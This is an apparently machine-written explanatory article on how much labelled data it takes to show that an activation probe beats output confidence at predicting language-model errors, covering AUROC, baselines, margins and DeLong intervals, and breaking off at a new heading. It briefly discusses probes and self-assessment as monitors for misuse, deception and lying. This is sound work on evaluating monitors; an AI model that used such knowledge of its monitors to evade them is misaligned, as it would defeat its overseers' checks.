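# How much evaluation data it takes to show that an activation probe beats output confidence

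## Probes, output confidence and the AUROC

An activation probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to predict something about the model's behaviour, often whether an answer is wrong. Researchers build probes to flag unreliable answers and to monitor models for misuse or deception. But a language model also computes a probability for every word it writes, and low probabilities tend to go with wrong answers. A probe is worth having only if it predicts errors better than those probabilities do, or improves predictions when combined with them. Testing this requires labelled examples, which are answers that a person or a checking program has marked right or wrong. A study with too few of them cannot determine whether the probe helps.

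### Activations and the linear probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. A series of layers revises the list, each mixing in information from earlier tokens, and the final version determines the probabilities for the next token. The intermediate lists are the activations, also called hidden states. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, probed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly released model with 28 layers and 3,584 numbers per token at each layer. A 100-token prompt therefore produces about ten million numbers.

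A probe usually takes only a sliver of this. The researcher picks a layer and a token position, or averages over several positions, and ends up with one list of numbers $x$ for each example. Mishra and colleagues got their best result from layer 18, at the last token of the prompt. A linear probe multiplies each number in $x$ by a weight, adds up the products and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

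$$s(x)=\sigma(w\cdot x+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to make the score high for examples labelled "wrong" and low for examples labelled "right". It does this by minimising the cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log$ of the probability that the probe gives to the true label. A confident mistake adds far more to this average than a hesitant one. The language model's weights do not change. With 3,584 weights and 134 training examples, as in the Qwen study, a probe can fit its training data perfectly by chance. A penalty on large weights reduces this risk but does not remove it.

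Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, repeats a common comparison of probes to thermometers, which take a reading at one spot without changing the system they measure. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, points out that a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not whether the model uses it.

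Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyber-attacks. Google DeepMind drew on their findings when it deployed misuse probes in the public versions of Gemini. Lindsey (2026) at Anthropic argues in *Interpretability team priorities update* that such monitors are becoming more urgent, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

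### Output confidence

The cheap alternative comes from the last step of the same computation. At each position the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and one token is then drawn. The mean token log-probability of an answer of $T$ tokens is the average

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the token that the model actually wrote. Take an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Their natural logarithms are −0.11, −0.22 and −0.69, and the mean is −0.34; values nearer to zero mean more confidence. Averaging has a price, as Klassert notes. A single doubtful token can disappear in the average of a long answer, yet a plain sum grows with the number of tokens and ends up partly measuring length.

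Token entropy uses the whole probability distribution at a position, including the tokens the model did not choose. It is $-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$, where $v$ ranges over the vocabulary. If one token has all the probability, the entropy is zero. Two tokens at 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33, and two at 0.5 each give 0.69.

To measure agreement among sampled answers, the researcher asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and takes the share in the largest group. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) define the measure this way in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. If four out of five answers match, the score is 0.8. This is a rough estimate of the probability that the model gives to the most common answer in any wording. It requires several generations, while the other two scores require none.

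### What a probe costs

Running a probe also takes little compute, since the model has already computed the activations. But a probe needs access to the model's internals, which Shi and colleagues describe as unavailable for most frontier models. It also needs labels for training, and it needs upkeep. Kramár and colleagues, for example, found that probes trained on short inputs failed to generalise to long ones, and that training directly on long inputs raised the cost of training more than tenfold.

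Raw log-probability and entropy need no labels, and they come with the answer when the provider exposes token probabilities. For a team that already has these scores, a probe is worth adding only if it predicts errors better than they do.

### The AUROC

Most of this literature scores detectors by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of wrong answers that a detector catches against the share of right answers that it flags by mistake, as the threshold for flagging moves from strict to lax. The area under it has a simpler meaning. Draw one wrong answer and one right answer at random; the AUROC is the probability that the detector gives the wrong one the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

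$$\text{AUROC}=P(S_{\text{wrong}}>S_{\text{right}})+\tfrac12 P(S_{\text{wrong}}=S_{\text{right}})$$

A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that scores every wrong answer higher than every right one has an AUROC of 1. Output confidence needs its sign flipped first, so that low confidence becomes a high score.

Suppose a probe scores three wrong answers at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three right answers at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one gives nine pairs. In the table, 1 marks a pair that the probe orders correctly, with the wrong answer scored higher.

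| | Right, 0.6 | Right, 0.3 | Right, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong, 0.9** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Wrong, 0.7** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Wrong, 0.4** | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Eight of the nine pairs are in order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. If the third wrong answer scored 0.1 instead of 0.4, all three of its pairs would be out of order and the AUROC would drop to 6/9, or 0.67. Changing the score of one answer would therefore move the AUROC by 0.22, more than many of the gains that probe studies report.

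Some reported gaps are large, but their size depends on the baseline. Kirin trained a probe on the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning about logic puzzles, before the model had stated any answer, and obtained an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for token confidence. On 1,164 further questions, however, token confidence combined with simple facts about the question predicted errors about as well as the probe did. In medical question answering, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that the probe's AUROC was 0.13 to 0.31 higher than that of token entropy. The researchers also asked each model whether its own answer was true and used the probability of "True" as the score. Against that baseline, the probe's lead shrank to 0.05 and 0.04 on two small models and nearly disappeared on two larger ones.

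### Calibration and false alarms

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score in the example above leaves it at 8/9, even though a stated 90% chance of error becomes 45%. Scores are calibrated if they match actual error rates, so that about 80% of answers scored 0.8 are wrong. Shi and colleagues found that rescaling confidence scores improved their overall calibration but did not necessarily make them better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

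The AUROC also averages over every possible threshold, whereas a working monitor uses one. Anthropic's misuse team therefore reports a catch rate at a fixed rate of false alarms. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that uses no activations, in which Claude assesses its own conversations. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, Claude flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful. Even 1% is a lot in production, since a million harmless conversations would produce ten thousand false alarms.

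A detector can have the higher AUROC and still miss more positive cases at the threshold that matters. Mishra and colleagues built families of physics problems that differed only in an irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of the laboratory, and trained a probe to predict in which families that detail would lower the model's confidence in the correct answer. (Their positive cases are sensitive families rather than wrong answers, but the statistics are the same.) The probe had an AUROC of 0.760, against 0.727 for a baseline classifier fitted to token entropy. The probe also had the better Brier score (the mean squared gap between predicted probability and outcome), at 0.204 against 0.214. At a 10% false-alarm rate, however, the probe missed 71.4% of the sensitive families and the baseline missed 64.3%. With 70 such families, that is a difference of five, which is too few to establish that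 the baseline is better at this threshold but enough to show that AUROC alone should not decide which detector to deploy.

### Training, validation and test data

None of these numbers is very informative when computed on the examples the probe was trained on, so researchers split their data into three sets. They fit the probe's weights on the training set. They use the validation set to choose among versions of the probe, such as probes on different layers, and to set the threshold for flagging. They report the result on the test set, which is a valid measure only if they didn't use that set to fit the probe or make these choices.

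In *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026), the researchers split one set of prompts into 1,596 for training, 532 for validation and 532 for testing, and used the validation data to choose a linear probe rather than a small neural network. In *LUMOS* (2026), the researchers trained a separate probe on every layer, picked the layer with the best AUROC on development (validation) data, and reported scores from the test set. The researchers behind the diffusion-model study *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) reported the highest AUROC across layers and acknowledge that they chose the layer on those same scores, not on separate data. Some layers will score well by luck, so the highest score reflects luck as well as the quality of the probe. The 0.760 from the physics study has the same weakness because it is the best score from 28 layers.

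Related examples can also leak between the sets. Kirin traced inflated results in earlier work to a random split that put rows built from the same source item in both sets, and now keeps all answers to a question in the same set.

A handful of examples may be enough to train a good probe, but measuring how good it is takes more. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained spam detectors on between one and ten positive examples. For the five best probes, adding 1,750 negatives raised the AUROC by an average of 0.045 over balanced training. Their main results used no validation set, because someone with so few positives could not spare any, but they still scored every probe on a held-out test set with equal numbers of each class.

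### Sampling error and the size of a study

If Mishra and colleagues had drawn a different 135 families of physics problems, they would have measured a somewhat different gap between the probe and the baseline. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. It shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as much data.

A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. If many teams repeated a study and each computed such an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For the physics probe, the estimated difference is +0.033 and the interval runs from −0.074 to +0.141, which implies a standard error of about 0.055. The data are compatible with a probe that is clearly worse than entropy and with one that is much better. Mishra and colleagues describe the probe and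 entropy as "on par", but it is safer to rely on their other statement, that their panel is too small to resolve differences of 0.03 to 0.05. Kirin calls such a result "unresolved".

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if the two detectors were equally good. By convention, researchers call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value for the physics comparison is about 0.55, so two equally good detectors would show a gap at least this large more often than not. People often misread a p-value of 0.55 as a 55% chance that the detectors are equally good.

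Power is the chance that a study will detect a gain of a given size if the gain is real. Researchers planning a study commonly aim for 80%. With a standard error of 0.055, a probe's true gain of 0.05 would reach significance only about 15% of the time.

The required number of examples grows with the inverse square of the gain in AUROC, so small gains take many more examples to demonstrate. Showing a gain of 0.10 takes under a hundred examples of each class at 80% power, if the two detectors agree moderately well about which answers look doubtful. A gain of 0.05 takes hundreds, and a gain of 0.02 takes thousands. Detectors that agree less, such as the physics probe and its entropy baseline, need more examples.

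## Stating the claim and choosing the baseline

"The probe works" can mean that the probe does better than guessing, that it beats output confidence, that combining the two works better than output confidence alone, or that the probe does about as well as output confidence with less compute. These claims need different tests, and a probe can pass one and fail another.

### Four claims and their intervals

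The baseline is the detector that the probe must beat or add to, and it has no access to activations. Let $A_P$ be the probe's AUROC and $A_B$ the baseline's. Let $A_{B+P}$ be the AUROC of a classifier that uses the baseline's inputs together with the probe's score. The lift is the gain $A_{B+P}-A_B$. The margin $m$ is the smallest gain that would matter in practice.

| Claim | Hypothesis | Interval that decides it |
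|---|---|---|
| The probe beats chance | $A_P>0.5$ | The interval for the probe's AUROC lies above 0.5 |
| The probe beats the baseline | $A_P-A_B>0$ | The interval for the AUROC difference lies above 0 |
| The probe adds to the baseline | $A_{B+P}-A_B>0$ | The interval for the lift lies above 0 |
| The probe is no worse than the baseline by more than the margin | $A_P-A_B>-m$ | The interval for the AUROC difference lies above $-m$ |

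Beating chance shows little by itself. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on 500 trivia questions. On Pythia-6.9B, an open model, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.660, compared with 0.761 for the length-adjusted probability of the answer, which needed no training.

A team that wants to replace its baseline with the probe needs the AUROC difference. But output confidence takes almost no extra compute, so most teams would keep it and run the probe alongside, and they need the lift. Medical statisticians draw the same distinction for new blood markers. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* recommends measuring a marker's contribution by comparing the existing model with the same model plus the marker, not with the marker alone.

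A nonsignificant difference does not establish the fourth claim. In the physics study by Mishra and colleagues, the interval's lower end is −0.074, so the probe could still be worse than fitted entropy by more than a margin of 0.05.

### Losing but adding, winning but adding little

Bansal and Pepe (2011), in *When Does Combining Markers Improve Classification Performance*, worked out how much a second marker adds to a first. Their subject was cancer screening, but the formulas apply to any two scores. Suppose that both scores follow bell curves, with the same spread for right and wrong answers. On the baseline, wrong answers average $\mu_B$ standard deviations higher than right ones, and on the probe $\mu_P$. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two scores among answers of the same kind (all right or all wrong). Each score alone has an AUROC of $\Phi(\mu/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the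 cumulative normal distribution. For the best combination, their result simplifies to

$$A_{B+P}=\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\mu_B^2+\mu_P^2-2\rho\,\mu_B\mu_P}{2(1-\rho^2)}}\right)$$

Take a baseline with an AUROC of 0.75 and a probe with 0.70, so that $\mu_B=0.954$ and $\mu_P=0.742$. The probe loses by 0.05. What it adds depends on the correlation:

| Correlation between the scores | AUROC of the combination | Lift |
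|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.804 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.761 | 0.011 |
| 0.78 | 0.750 | 0 |

With no correlation, the losing probe adds more than 0.05. At a correlation of 0.78, the best combination gives it a weight of zero.

A score that cannot predict errors alone can still improve the baseline when the two are combined. If the probe's AUROC is 0.5 and the correlation is 0.5, the combination reaches 0.782. For example, the score might measure how rare the words in an answer are. Rare words lower the token probabilities of both right and wrong answers, so correcting for rarity removes noise from the baseline even though rarity does not predict errors.

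Now suppose the probe has an AUROC of 0.76, the baseline is still at 0.75, and the correlation between them is 0.95. Combining them gives 0.760, a gain of 0.01 over the baseline. In principle, a probe that beats the baseline always adds at least its lead, because the combination could give the baseline no weight, but here it adds almost nothing more. A large enough test set would show that the gain is above zero, but that would not make it worth having. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guideline for cancer research, warns that a marker very highly correlated with cheaper routine measurements is unlikely to be clinically useful as a replacement or an addition.

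These formulas assume that the best weights are known. Bansal and Pepe point out that a combination with poorly estimated weights can do worse than either score alone. Testing a lift also raises other statistical problems, which a later section covers.

### Fixing the margin in advance

If the test set is large enough, the confidence interval for any real difference, however small, will exclude zero. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) used a very large test set in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. They collected 144,000 attempts at hard mathematics problems from each of two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and trained a probe to predict whether the final answer was right. The probe was a small transformer with 15.5 or 17.1 million parameters that took in activations from two layers at each step of the reasoning.

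Before evaluating any probe, they set a margin of 0.05 over the strongest baseline they had tested that used no hidden states. For this task, that baseline was a classifier built from decision trees, using eleven features of the written reasoning. These features include how often the model checks its work or backtracks, where the final answer appears, and the number and length of the sentences.

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
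|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the text features | 0.755 | 0.738 |
| Decision trees on the same features (the baseline) | 0.778 | 0.773 |
| Probe | 0.814 | 0.809 |
| Probe minus baseline, with 95% interval | +0.035 (0.032 to 0.039) | +0.036 (0.032 to 0.040) |
| Lift from adding the probe's score | +0.037 (0.034 to 0.040) | +0.041 (0.037 to 0.045) |

The differences are roughly twenty standard errors from zero, so chance in the choice of problems does not explain them. But both intervals end well below 0.05, the smallest difference that Subhnil and colleagues had decided would count. The probe beats the baseline and adds to it, though by less than that, which is a much firmer result than an unresolved comparison.

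The table also shows that the verdict depends on the baseline. Replacing logistic regression with decision trees, on the same eleven features, raised the baseline's score by 0.024 on one model and 0.035 on the other. Against logistic regression, the probe would have led by 0.059 and 0.071, clearing the margin on both models. An even better text classifier might shrink the remaining gap further, and the eleven features include no token probabilities.

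Choosing the margin before seeing the results prevents researchers from picking one that decides the outcome. Subhnil and colleagues found a lead of 0.036. If they had chosen the margin afterward, they could have made the probe a success by picking 0.03 or a failure by picking 0.04.

The number should depend on what the detector is for. Under the bell-curve model above, at a 10% false-alarm rate, a detector with an AUROC of 0.78 catches about 42% of wrong answers, one with 0.81 catches 48%, and one with 0.83 catches 53%. Raising AUROC from 0.78 by 0.03 thus catches about six more errors per hundred wrong answers, and raising it by 0.05 catches about ten more. The smaller gain might well justify using a probe in a hospital but not in a shopping assistant.

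A study must also say what "meeting the margin" means. Subhnil and colleagues required the estimate to reach 0.05 and the interval to exclude zero. A stricter rule requires the whole interval to lie above 0.05. In another of their tests, a classifier used sparse features computed from the activations to distinguish problems beyond the model's ability from problems where one bad step had ruined a recoverable attempt. It beat the strongest baseline by 0.055 on the 8B model and 0.049 on the 4B model. The 8B result passes their rule and the 4B result fails it. Both fail the stricter rule, because the intervals include 0.05 in all six repetitions of the test. Reordering the rows of the same data moved one baseline's AUROC by about 0.01, so the 4B model's 0.001 shortfall means little.

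The stricter rule is better for a claim that the gain is at least 0.05, but it requires more data. If the true gain is exactly 0.05, the estimate will reach 0.05 about half the time, but the whole interval will lie above 0.05 only about 2.5% of the time, regardless of the number of examples.

### A ladder of baselines

Each baseline below tests a different explanation for a probe's success. If the probe clearly beats the baseline, or improves predictions when combined with it, that explanation does not fully account for the probe's success.

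| Baseline | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| Raw log-probability or entropy | The probe repeats the doubt already visible in the token probabilities |
| Several probability statistics, in a classifier fitted on the probe's training labels | The probe leads because it had labels and output confidence had none |
| Length and difficulty of the question | The probe recognises long or hard questions |
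| A text classifier on the same tokens | The probe picks up clues in the wording |
| Agreement among sampled answers | The probe measures an inconsistency that repeated sampling would reveal |

Some probes do not beat even raw output confidence. Roy and colleagues compared the two on seven models, and output confidence had the higher AUROC on five, by 0.023 to 0.101, even though the probes had labels and their reported score was the best of five token positions. The probes led only on the two smallest models, by 0.032 and 0.008. Those models got just 66 and 48 of the 500 questions right, so these leads are weak evidence that the probes are better.

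When a fitted probe beats a raw score such as mean log-probability, the result is harder to interpret because only the probe was trained on labels. Suppose most of a model's errors in a dataset are on history questions. A probe trained on several hundred labelled answers can learn to recognise those questions. The probe's lead then reflects both the information in the activations and the training on labels, and separating the two requires a baseline trained on the same labels.

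Fitting a logistic regression to mean log-probability alone would only rescale the scores, leaving the AUROC unchanged unless it reversed their order. Labels help when the baseline combines several inputs. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) lists suitable inputs, including the lowest log-probability in the answer, the spread, the largest jump between neighbouring tokens and the entropy at the last token. *PARALLAX* (2026) includes a logistic classifier on statistics of this kind that uses no activations and adds about two milliseconds.

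Some probes pass this test. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested three families of models on questions about financial reports. On one dataset, FinQA, the probe beat the best single output signal by 0.13 to 0.15. On another, TAT-QA, the data did not show which was better. The paper also fitted a classifier to the output signals together. Among the FinQA answers that the models gave confidently, a probe applied before the answer began still beat that classifier by 0.07 to 0.16, with intervals that exclude zero. Restricting the test to confident answers puts output confidence at a disadvantage, because it varies less among them. But output confidence misses confident errors, so a probe that catches them is likely to add information.

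Length and difficulty are easy to record and often predict errors well. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the models correctly answered 62%, 33% and 20% of the questions in three categories. Hidden states improved the accuracy of predicting whether an answer was correct by 2.4 percentage points over a baseline that used the category, which was within the noise between folds of the data. Kirin's study also found that hidden states added little across questions once the baseline included difficulty. However, a deployed monitor might not have access to a question's category, so a probe that only detects hard questions could still be useful. It would not show that the model has any information about whether a particular answer is right.

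A given model always produces the same hidden states from the same tokens, so a probe on those states cannot do better than the best possible predictor from the text, as Subhnil and colleagues note. "Information beyond the text" can only mean information that the tested text classifier failed to extract, so beating a weak classifier proves little. Mishra and colleagues' probe, for instance, beats a word-frequency classifier by 0.11, more than three times its lead over fitted entropy.

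A strong text baseline may be another language model. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to judge whether a transcript contained a lie. These detectors are not probes, because fine-tuning changed the models' weights. Training raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data. On other kinds it was 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than prompting the untrained model. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts. A lie-detection probe should be compared with a baseline of this sort on kinds of lie that the probe was not trained on.

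Sampled agreement takes the most compute, and a careless set-up can make it look worse than it is. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* drew three samples and used the share that matched the model's original answer as the score. That score has only four possible values, so many pairs of answers tie and get only half credit.

A worse mismatch arises when the two detectors judge different material. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, gave three models ready-made answers to questions, one true and one false per question. Linear probes on the activations for those answers reached AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00, while no sampling method exceeded 0.541. The sampling methods used only the question, so they gave about the same score to its true and false answers. This forces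 the AUROC towards 0.5 however well the model can distinguish them. Aiersilan acknowledges that the low scores come from this design, not from a weakness of sampling. A fair baseline would score the supplied answer, for example by its log-probability or by asking the model whether it is true.

A serious comparison tests the probe against the strongest of these baselines, or against one classifier that uses all their features. In the test with the two kinds of failed problem, Subhnil and colleagues fitted two types of classifier on each of six sets of features, and compared the probe with whichever of these twelve baselines scored highest. Picking the highest of twelve scores slightly favours the baseline, which is better than favouring the probe.

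### Probes that are earlier or cheaper

Roy and colleagues accept that output confidence detects errors better in their larger models, but they argue that a probe can flag a likely error before the model writes anything, whereas the confidence scores they use require a finished answer. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) likewise treats detection before and after the answer as separate settings. With an early warning, a system could avoid generating a long answer or send the question to a better model.

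This claim needs a baseline that is available equally early. Once a model has processed the prompt, it has computed the probabilities for its first output token, so the entropy of that distribution is available as soon as the activations are. The length, topic and wording of the question are also available by then. Roy and colleagues compared their early probes with the same probes at later positions and with confidence over the whole answer, but not with these early signals. A probe meant to work before the answer must also be trained and tested on activations that precede the answer. *PARALLAX* marks one result as an artefact because the supposedly earlier hidden states encoded the answer text.

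Early detection also has to be accurate enough to act on. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's AUROC before the first output token was 0.630. Under the bell-curve model, a probe with that AUROC catches about 21% of wrong answers at a 10% false-alarm rate. The model answered 64% of the questions correctly, so out of a thousand questions, the probe would flag about 75 that the model would get wrong and 64 that it would get right. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a flag triggers, and a study making this claim should report the computation saved and the correct answers lost.

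The argument that probes save compute is easier to test. Aiersilan's sampling methods needed five or ten extra generations per question, while a probe needs one pass through the model, so a probe that only matches sampled agreement is still useful. The evaluation has to show that the probe is worse than sampling by no more than the margin. If the margin is 0.03, an interval of −0.025 to +0.005 for the probe's score minus sampling's supports that claim, while an interval of −0.06 to +0.04 does not, although both include zero.

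Another alternative to the probe, besides sampling, is a classifier on token probabilities, which takes about as little compute as a probe and needs no access to activations. If the classifier also comes within 0.03 of sampling, saving compute is not a reason to prefer the probe. The probe then has to beat the classifier, or improve results when added to it, by enough to justify the access and upkeep it requires.

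## The DeLong interval for a difference between two AUROCs

*Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*, by DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), presents a widely used method for computing the standard error of an AUROC difference. They designed it for diagnostic tests performed on the same patients, and it applies equally to two detectors that score the same answers. It needs only the scores and labels, and it does not assume that the scores are normally distributed.

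### From pairs to single answers

With $m$ wrong answers and $n$ right ones, the AUROC is an average over $mn$ pairs. These pairs are not independent. If one wrong answer scores below every right answer, all $n$ of its pairs are out of order. Treating each pair as a separate observation makes the standard error much too small.

DeLong's method works with answers instead of pairs and gives each answer a placement value. For a wrong answer, this is the share of right answers that score below it. For a right answer, it is the share of wrong answers that score above it. Ties count as half. If $x_i$ is the score of a wrong answer and $y_j$ the score of a right one, the placement values are

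$$V_i=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\phi(x_i,y_j),\qquad W_j=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\phi(x_i,y_j)$$

where $\phi$ is 1 if $x_i>y_j$, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise. Both sets have the same mean, which is the AUROC. To see why, picture the pairs in a grid with one row for each wrong answer and one column for each right answer. The $V_i$ are the averages of the rows and the $W_j$ are the averages of the columns, so both average to the mean of the whole grid.

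A measured AUROC $\hat A$ differs from the true value $A$ because the study happened to draw these particular wrong answers and these particular right ones. To a close approximation, the two kinds of luck add up:

$$\hat A-A\approx\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}(V_i-A)+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(W_j-A)$$

(Strictly, the placement values in this formula compare each answer with the whole population, and the study estimates them from its sample.) The draw of wrong answers does not affect the draw of right ones, so the variances of the two averages also add up. The variance of an average of $m$ independent values is the variance of one value divided by $m$. This gives

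$$\text{Var}(\hat A)\approx\frac{s_V^2}{m}+\frac{s_W^2}{n}$$

where $s^2$ is the sample variance, the sum of squared distances from the mean divided by the number of values minus one.

The extension to two detectors takes one more step. For each answer, subtract its placement value under the baseline from its placement value under the probe. Call these differences $D_i$ for the wrong answers and $E_j$ for the right ones. Their means both equal the AUROC difference, and its standard error is

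$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s_D^2}{m}+\frac{s_E^2}{n}}$$

The 95% interval is the AUROC difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives $z$, and comparing $z$ with the standard normal distribution gives the p-value. A test of whether the gain exceeds a margin subtracts the margin from the difference before dividing.

Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013) point out in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* that the exact variance has a third, much smaller term, which DeLong's method drops. They compared the method with a version that keeps the term and found no practically important difference.

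### A calculation with nine answers

Suppose a model gets four questions wrong and five right. The uncertainty score below is output confidence with its sign flipped, so a higher score on either detector means a riskier answer.

| Answer | Probe score | Uncertainty score | Placement value, probe | Placement value, uncertainty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
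| Wrong | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.40 | +0.60 |
| Wrong | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| Wrong | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Right | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Right | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.50 | +0.25 |
| Right | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Right | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| Right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The third wrong answer has a probe score of 0.6, which is higher than the probe scores of four of the five right answers, so its placement value for the probe is 0.8. Its uncertainty score of 0.7 is higher than those of all five right answers, so its placement value for uncertainty is 1. The difference is −0.2.

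The probe's placement values average 0.85 over the four wrong answers and also over the five right ones. The uncertainty score's values average 0.75 over each group. The AUROC difference is therefore 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10.

For the four wrong answers, the squared distances of the differences from 0.10 are 0.01, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which add up to 0.36. Dividing by three gives a sample variance of 0.12, and dividing that by the number of wrong answers, four, gives 0.03. For the five right answers, the squared distances add up to 0.075. Dividing by four gives a sample variance of 0.01875, and dividing that by the number of right answers, five, gives 0.00375. The variance of the AUROC difference is 0.03 + 0.00375 = 0.03375, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.184.

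The 95% interval runs from −0.26 to 0.46, with $z = 0.54$ and $p \approx 0.59$. Nine answers are too few to distinguish a probe that is far better than output confidence from one that is far worse.

In the same table, counting pairs as independent understates the standard error of the probe's own AUROC. The probe orders 17 of the 20 pairs correctly. If these were 20 separate trials, the standard error would be 0.080, but the placement values give 0.138.

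### Pairing and agreement between the detectors

The variance of the difference can also be written as

$$\text{Var}(\hat A_P)+\text{Var}(\hat A_B)-2\,\text{Cov}(\hat A_P,\hat A_B)$$

Grolleau, Tibshirani and Chen (2025), in *powerROC*, use this form and note that the covariance is typically positive when both detectors score the same examples. A positive covariance makes the interval narrower. In the nine-answer example, pairing has very different effects on the two classes:

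| Contribution to the variance | Detectors treated as independent | Paired |
|---|---|---|
| Four wrong answers | 0.0317 | 0.0300 |
| Five right answers | 0.0225 | 0.0038 |
| Total | 0.0542 | 0.0338 |
| Standard error | 0.233 | 0.184 |

Scoring both detectors on the same examples reduces the variance only to the extent that they rank those examples alike. Here they rank the right answers in nearly the same way, so pairing removes 83% of the variance from that class, but they rank the wrong answers differently, and pairing removes only 5% of the variance from those.

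In simulations by Shu and Zou (2022), reported in *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies*, scores with correlations of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 within each class produced estimated AUROCs with correlations of about 0.15, 0.42 and 0.71. If both AUROCs have the same standard error, pairing shrinks the standard error of their difference by 8%, 24% and 46%, respectively.

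Two detectors with similar training can agree more than that. Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, fine-tuned two language models to predict dementia from people's health histories. They tested both on the same 853 people, of whom about 190 were later diagnosed. The AUROCs were 0.849 and 0.839, and the paired DeLong test gave a p-value of 0.235, which implies a standard error of about 0.008. With this many cases, each AUROC alone would have a standard error of roughly 0.018, so treating the two as independent would give about 0.026, three times too much. Even with that help from pairing, the interval runs from about −0.01 to +0.03. (The p-value also takes no account of selection: each AUROC was the best of 252 configurations on that test set.)

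A probe that ranks the answers differently from output confidence often has more to add to it, but the interval for the difference between their AUROCs is wider.

### The rarer class

The formula divides one variance by the number of wrong answers and the other by the number of right ones. When one class is much smaller, its term usually makes up most of the total, so collecting more examples of the larger class barely narrows the interval.

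The physics study by Mishra and colleagues gives a realistic value for these variances. Its standard error of about 0.055, from 70 families in one class and 65 in the other, implies a variance of about 0.10 for the differences in placement value. With that variance in both classes, the standard error would be:

| Wrong answers | Right answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 0.0333 |
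| 100 | 1,800 | 0.0325 |
| 200 | 900 | 0.0247 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.0200 |

Adding 900 right answers to the first row reduces the standard error by about 3%, while adding 100 wrong answers reduces it by 26%. With only 100 wrong answers, no number of right answers can bring the standard error below 0.0316. A study that reports only "1,000 test examples" therefore omits the number of wrong answers, which matters most for the standard error.

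In the nine-answer example, the wrong answers account for 89% of the variance, mostly because the detectors disagree about them and only slightly because there are four wrong answers and five correct ones. The larger class can contribute most of the variance if the detectors disagree much more about its members, so both classes' variance terms are worth reporting.

Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014), in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)*, tested a shortcut that ignores class sizes and computes an interval for a single AUROC from the AUROC and the total number of examples. They measured its coverage, the share of simulated intervals that contain the true value. Median coverage was about 95% when the classes were equal in size, but fell to 76% when one class had nine times as many examples as the other. Readers who try to reconstruct an interval from a paper that gives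 only its total sample size will run into the same problem.

### Why overlapping intervals are the wrong test

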